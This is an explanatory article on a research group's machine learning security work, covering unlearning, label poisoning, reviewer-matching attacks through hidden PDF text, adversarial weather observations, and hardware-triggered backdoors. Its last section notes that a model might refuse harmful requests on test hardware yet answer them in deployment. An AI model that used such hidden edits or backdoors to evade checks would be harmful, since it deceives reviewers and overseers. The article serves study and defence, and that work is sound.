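The original model's exposure exceeds the maximum at every length, probably because the researchers estimated ranks instead of counting them. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores of a sample of numbers and read the rank off the curve, as Warnecke explains. According to *The Secret Sharer*, exposure estimated this way has no upper limit. An estimate of 43 corresponds to a rank far below 1, which is impossible, but it indicates that the model ranked the number first by a wide margin. For five digits, the researchers could have avoided the problem by scoring all 100,000 possibilities.

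The values after unlearning are more worrying. A number the model has never seen has a median exposure of 1, and an exposure of 0 means the number is the least likely of all the possible numbers. Warnecke and colleagues report values below 0.001, which would place a five-digit number among the 70 or so that the model is least likely to produce. If these estimates are right, the updates overshot, and an attacker who suspected that the operator had removed a number could search about 70 candidates instead of 100,000. The paper also gives an exposure of zero for retraining "by design", although a retrained model would typically be nearer 1.

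The researchers used exposure to choose τ and the best of three replacement texts, so the exposure they reported is not an independent test here either. Still, the model stopped producing the number, while fine-tuning left exposure close to or above the maximum for all but the longest number. The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining and reduced accuracy only slightly when it changed fewer than 1,000 points. The second-order update was 28 times faster than retraining, even though it ran on an ordinary processor and retraining used a graphics card.

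The group later criticised the exposure metric for another reason in *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026), a study of models that predict where people will go next. They point out that exposure works for rare secrets that are irrelevant to a model's task, such as a telephone number in a novel. In location data, however, the daily routine that identifies a person is also what the model needs to learn. In some settings, up to 85% of the training trajectories showed strong signs of memorisation, and the researchers' own measures for individual trajectories did not correlate with exposure. The telephone number was therefore a fairly easy case for unlearning, because the model could forget it without getting worse at its task.

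### Repairing false labels

The third experiment dealt with poisoning. The researchers took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and swapped labels between pairs of classes, for example labeling some cats as trucks and some trucks as cats. This lowered an image classifier's accuracy, originally 87%, by about ten percentage points on average. They then tried to repair the classifier by unlearning the false labels.

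With 2,500 false labels, both updates brought the accuracy close to its original level. With 10,000, a fifth of the training data, neither could restore it, possibly because the researchers updated only the last layers of the network, so the earlier layers kept whatever they had learned from the false labels. Sharding worked with any number of false labels because it retrained everything, but it had the lowest accuracy and saved no time.

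The first-order update took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining. Fine-tuning was as fast as the update and worked about as well, so there is little reason to prefer the new method for this task, although fine-tuning had failed to erase the telephone number.

### Deep networks and large language models

All three experiments depend on knowing exactly what to remove. An operator who does not know that a model has memorised an address cannot correct it. In images, a feature can be hard even to locate, because something like a pointed nose does not have its own column in the data. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024), a later study of feature unlearning, treats removing such features from a face dataset without annotations as one of the hardest cases.

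Deep networks also violate the assumptions behind influence functions. The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse and that retraining would lead to a nearby point. Training a deep network often stops before it reaches a minimum, and a second run can end at a quite different point. Warnecke's review of related work includes a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues on why influence functions no longer approximate retraining in deep networks. The finding that the text generator stopped producing the number still holds, but success in one test is no reason to believe the whole model resembles a retrained one.

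The largest network in the experiments had 42 million parameters. Modern language models have billions, and Warnecke suggests that they may need different methods. Researchers also dispute whether unlearning in such models deletes information or only suppresses it. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) cites *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a study of reversibility in large language models from this year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Exposure cannot settle the question, because it measures only how likely a model is to produce a text. A stricter test would train the model a little further on other data and check whether the secret came back. Warnecke and colleagues did not try this, so their text generator may still have contained traces of the number.

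### Proving that a company has unlearned something

A person who asks a company to remove their data usually has to trust that it did so. The company may prefer to do nothing, because unlearning costs money and can make the model worse. Inspecting the model does not prove that the data was removed, since training with and without a particular data point can produce identical parameters.

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues therefore proposed that the company prove what it did. Thorsten Eisenhofer began this work as an intern at the Vector Institute in Canada and presented it at SaTML in April 2025, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in Rieck's group.

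In their system, the company first publishes a cryptographic proof that it trained the model on a particular dataset, without revealing the dataset to its users. When someone requests a deletion, the company proves that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the person's record is no longer in the training data. Each later update also needs a proof, so the company cannot secretly put the record back. The proofs are short, and checking one takes much less work than repeating the computation. The researchers tested the system with linear and logistic regression and simple neural networks, and found that proving the unlearning added little overhead to proving the training.

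The system handles whole data records, so it would need to be extended to cover a single feature or label. It also does not stop a company from adding the same data again under a fake user's name, which Eisenhofer and colleagues leave as an open problem. The proof shows only that the company ran the procedure, so if the procedure is approximate, as two of the three they tested are, the model may still contain some of what the user wanted removed.

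## How inputs can be crafted to mislead a whole system

Unlearning can repair a model after someone has tampered with its training data, but it does not help against an attacker who changes only the input. An app could fool the small malware detector described earlier by requesting one extra permission, but most real systems are harder to mislead. Several programs may process a document before a model receives it, and the altered document still has to serve its purpose. Eisenhofer and colleagues dealt with both difficulties in their 2023 attack on software that assigns reviewers to scientific papers.

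### How the software ranks reviewers

Major machine learning conferences regularly receive more than 10,000 submissions and have over 7,000 reviewers, too many for the organisers to match by hand. At the time of the study, the usual matching tool was the Toronto Paper Matching System. Its code is not public, so the researchers attacked Autobid, an open-source program with the same design. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading security conference, had used Autobid in 2017 and 2018.

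Autobid extracts the text from a PDF file, drops common words such as "the", and reduces the rest to their stems, so "attacker" and "attackable" both become "attack". It then counts how often each stem occurs, ignoring word order.

The next step uses a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). A topic is a list of words with probabilities. In a topic about cryptography, for instance, "key" and "cipher" would be likely. LDA works out the topics from the reviewers' publications without any labels, and then estimates which mixture of topics best accounts for a paper's word counts. It does the same for each reviewer's collected publications. The reviewer's score for the paper is the dot product of the two mixtures:

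score = Σₜ (share of topic t in the paper) × (share of topic t in the reviewer's publications)

Suppose there are three topics: cryptography, network security and usability. A paper with the mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is mainly about cryptography. Reviewer A, with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gets a score of 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. Reviewer B, a network security specialist with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), gets 0.24. If the author keeps the research the same but changes the wording until the mixture is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), A's score falls to 0.37 and B's rises to 0.52.

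The same change would raise the score of another reviewer, C, whose mixture is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), from 0.29 to 0.49. An author who wants B but not C therefore needs words that are typical of B's work but not of C's.

### From word counts to a plausible paper

Autobid's feature space is the set of all possible lists of word counts, and its problem space is the set of actual documents. Autobid turns every document into exactly one list, but no reliable method turns a list back into a document. Many lists, such as one with 300 occurrences of "cipher" and nothing else, do not correspond to any paper that a person could submit.

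Even finding suitable word counts is hard. LDA provides no gradient, and earlier researchers had shown that manipulating its estimates is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. The team's program instead tries many combinations of words, favors those that distinguish the desired reviewer from close competitors, and keeps the most promising.

The program then edits the paper to produce those counts. It can change the visible text, the way the file encodes characters, or parts of the file that software reads but people do not see. Only visible edits have an innocent explanation, because an author can pass them off as clumsy writing.

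A sentence added to include one word also brings in other words, which may help the wrong reviewer or the right one. The program therefore recounts the words in the edited paper and continues the search from there, leaving out any words it could not change. In one experiment that allowed all three kinds of edit, a single pass succeeded for 77% of the targets, and repeated passes raised this to 100%.

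### Results of the simulation

The team simulated the assignment of papers to reviewers for S&P 2022, using the real committee of 165 reviewers and 20 publications to represent each one. Submissions are confidential, so the researchers used 32 accepted papers whose source files were public. Each paper went to the five reviewers with the highest scores. The attacker tried to bring in someone ranked sixth to tenth, remove someone from the top five, or both. The researchers chose nearby ranks because a paper that reached a reviewer from an unrelated field would look suspicious.

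When the attacker had full access to the system, the attack succeeded in 99.7% of cases and typically took seven minutes. It needed about 704 word changes to select a reviewer, 1,032 to reject one and 2,059 to replace one with another. Each added or removed word counts as one change, even if the same word is added repeatedly. The researchers call the first two figures averages in one place and medians in another, and these could differ widely because individual attacks needed between 9 and 22,621 changes.

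The papers averaged 7,649 words, so selecting a reviewer took word changes equal to about 9% of the text, and rejecting one took about 13%. Rejection is harder because the top-ranked reviewers share many topics with the paper and with each other. Choosing all five reviewers took a median of 5,968 changes and worked only 65% of the time.

These results depend on hidden edits, which let the program change any number of words. When the researchers allowed only a limited number of visible edits, the success rate was 40.75% on easier targets that needed at most 1,000 changes. Allowing four times as many visible edits raised it to 67%. These figures are more useful than the 99.7% for judging what a cautious author could do.

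An author would not normally have access to the conference's model either. But committees are often public, so the author can collect the reviewers' publications and train a substitute. LDA gives noticeably different results from one training run to the next, even on the same data, so the team looked for changes that worked on up to eight substitutes at once. This gave success rates of up to 90% for selecting a reviewer and 81% for rejecting one. Training the substitutes on different publications from the real system made little difference.

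Using eight substitutes instead of one also raised the median number of changes to a paper from 1,990 to 7,556, almost as many as there are words in an average submission. The team used hidden edits in these experiments, so the 90% figure does not apply to an author who changes only what reviewers can see.

### Would anyone notice?

The researchers asked 21 people working in security to write a short review of one paper each. Twelve received a manipulated paper and nine received an original. The researchers asked whether the paper might have been manipulated only after the review was written. The manipulated papers contained limited edits to the text and character encoding. The researchers left out the other kind of edit because reviewers cannot see it.

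Participants were suspicious of only one of the twelve manipulated papers, for reasons unrelated to the attack, and of two of the nine originals. This suggests that the edits are hard to spot, but the study is too small to show how hard. If reviewers could recognise a quarter of such papers, a group of twelve would still catch one or none about one time in six. Seven of the participants had also never written a review.

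When the team replaced normal text extraction with optical character recognition, which reads the page as it appears to a person, attacks hidden in the encoding or file format failed completely. Attacks through visible text worked as well as before. Recognition took 56 seconds per paper instead of 0.14. For 10,000 submissions, that comes to about six and a half days on one machine, or much less on several, so a large conference could probably manage it. The same precaution would be useful when reviewers give papers to a language model, since hidden text could then influence the review.

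The main simulation also left out bidding by reviewers, conflicts of interest, and limits on how many papers one reviewer could receive, all of which are part of a real assignment. In a separate test with such a limit and between 200 and 1,000 competing submissions, the success rate fell slightly as submissions increased. An author can compensate by pushing the wanted reviewer further ahead of the others, but this requires more changes. The team told the developers of both matching systems about the attack.

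### Newer matching software

By 2024, many machine learning conferences used SPECTER, a neural network that represents a paper's title and abstract as 768 numbers. It is trained to give two papers similar numbers if one cites the other. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah tested it on data from NeurIPS 2023, with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers, in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (December 2024).

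In their attack, an author and a reviewer work together. The reviewer selects which past publications represent them, and the author adapts the abstract to match. A reviewer who started in 101st place for a paper reached the top five about 92% of the time. The reviewer's selection alone was enough in 41% of cases.

This is a much higher success rate than Eisenhofer's team achieved with visible edits, and from a much lower starting rank. But a cooperating reviewer helps considerably, so the comparison does not show that SPECTER is weaker than LDA. Hsieh and colleagues also measured only the ranking by text, not the final assignment. In their test, human readers complained more about the coherence or consistency of manipulated abstracts, but they complained about unaltered ones often enough to give a dishonest author an excuse. The conference platform has since introduced safeguards, which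 at least one major conference has used.

### False weather forecasts

The reviewer attack exploits a whole chain of software, from the PDF reader to the ranking. In 2025 the Berlin group examined the sources of a model's data and the software that performs its calculations, which are two other parts of such chains.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a weather model from Google, in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. GenCast represents the atmosphere as values on a global grid. It produces a forecast from the two latest states by starting with random noise and removing it in 40 steps, then uses that forecast as input for the next one. Calculating a gradient through the whole process would take too much computation, so the researchers approximated each forecast with two steps.

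They chose 100 sites from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, with a random date in 2022 for each. They then altered the data from two days earlier to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. The noise they had to add was only about 0.08% of the usual error of a short-range forecast for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. Even a test given the exact amount of noise to expect would have detected only about 3% of the attacks. In another experiment, they moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

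The paper's abstract gives the size of the attack as less than 0.1% of the measurements. This is misleading because the experiments limited the size of the changes, not the number of values changed.

The reviewer study produced actual PDF files, but the weather study changed the grid directly, which meteorologists calculate from satellites, balloons, ground stations and other sources. A real attacker would have to falsify some of those readings in a way that produces the right grid. Imgrund and colleagues argue that this is plausible because their noise limit is less than a single satellite could cause, but they did not test it. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, which are public for many leading weather models, and may have to continue the deception as new forecasts replace old ones.

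Checking each extreme forecast against a traditional weather model could expose some invented storms. It would not help when the attack hides a real storm, because there would be no extreme forecast to check.

### One model, different answers

Neural networks rely on numerical libraries to multiply large matrices. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same model can produce slightly different outputs. This rarely matters unless an input lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

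*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed how to create such inputs on purpose. The method gives each library a different target class, and the competing gradients pull an image towards the boundary. The result must be a valid image with whole-number pixel values, which rules out most tiny adjustments.

The researchers tested every pair of six libraries on three image collections. When both libraries ran on ordinary processors, the method succeeded for 9% to 18% of the images in CIFAR10 and 27% to 44% in ImageNet, a collection of more detailed photographs. When one was Nvidia's library, the rates rose to 95% to 96% for CIFAR10 and 100% for ImageNet. Nvidia's library runs on graphics processors, so these pairs also differ in hardware. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to different code for convolution, an operation that image networks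 use heavily.

Their defence adds a tiny amount of noise calculated from the input and a secret key. The same input always gets the same answer, but an attacker without the key cannot predict which side of the boundary it will fall on. This reduced the attack's success rate to between zero and 0.69% on the two smaller collections without making the models less accurate. Rieck told BIFOLD that the defence makes attacks much harder but that the underlying weakness is not easy to remove. Since the images are designed to be borderline cases, a system that refuses to decide when two classes are nearly tied would probably stop many of them too.

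Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, by Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, shows that someone who supplies a model can make it misclassify a chosen input on one type of graphics processor but not on another. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, by Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, finds that a language model's answers can reveal which software and hardware it runs on.

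In the DISTEL project, the Machine Learning and Security research group will use differential testing to look systematically for such differences between language models. This means giving the same input to systems that should behave alike and investigating where their outputs differ. The group wants to find out whether the differences affect security and look for ways to reduce the resulting risks, according to BIFOLD's job advertisement *Research Assistant (E13, Machine Learning Group, IV-40/25)*. One such risk is that a model could refuse a harmful request on the machine where its developers test it but answer the same request on the machines that serve customers.
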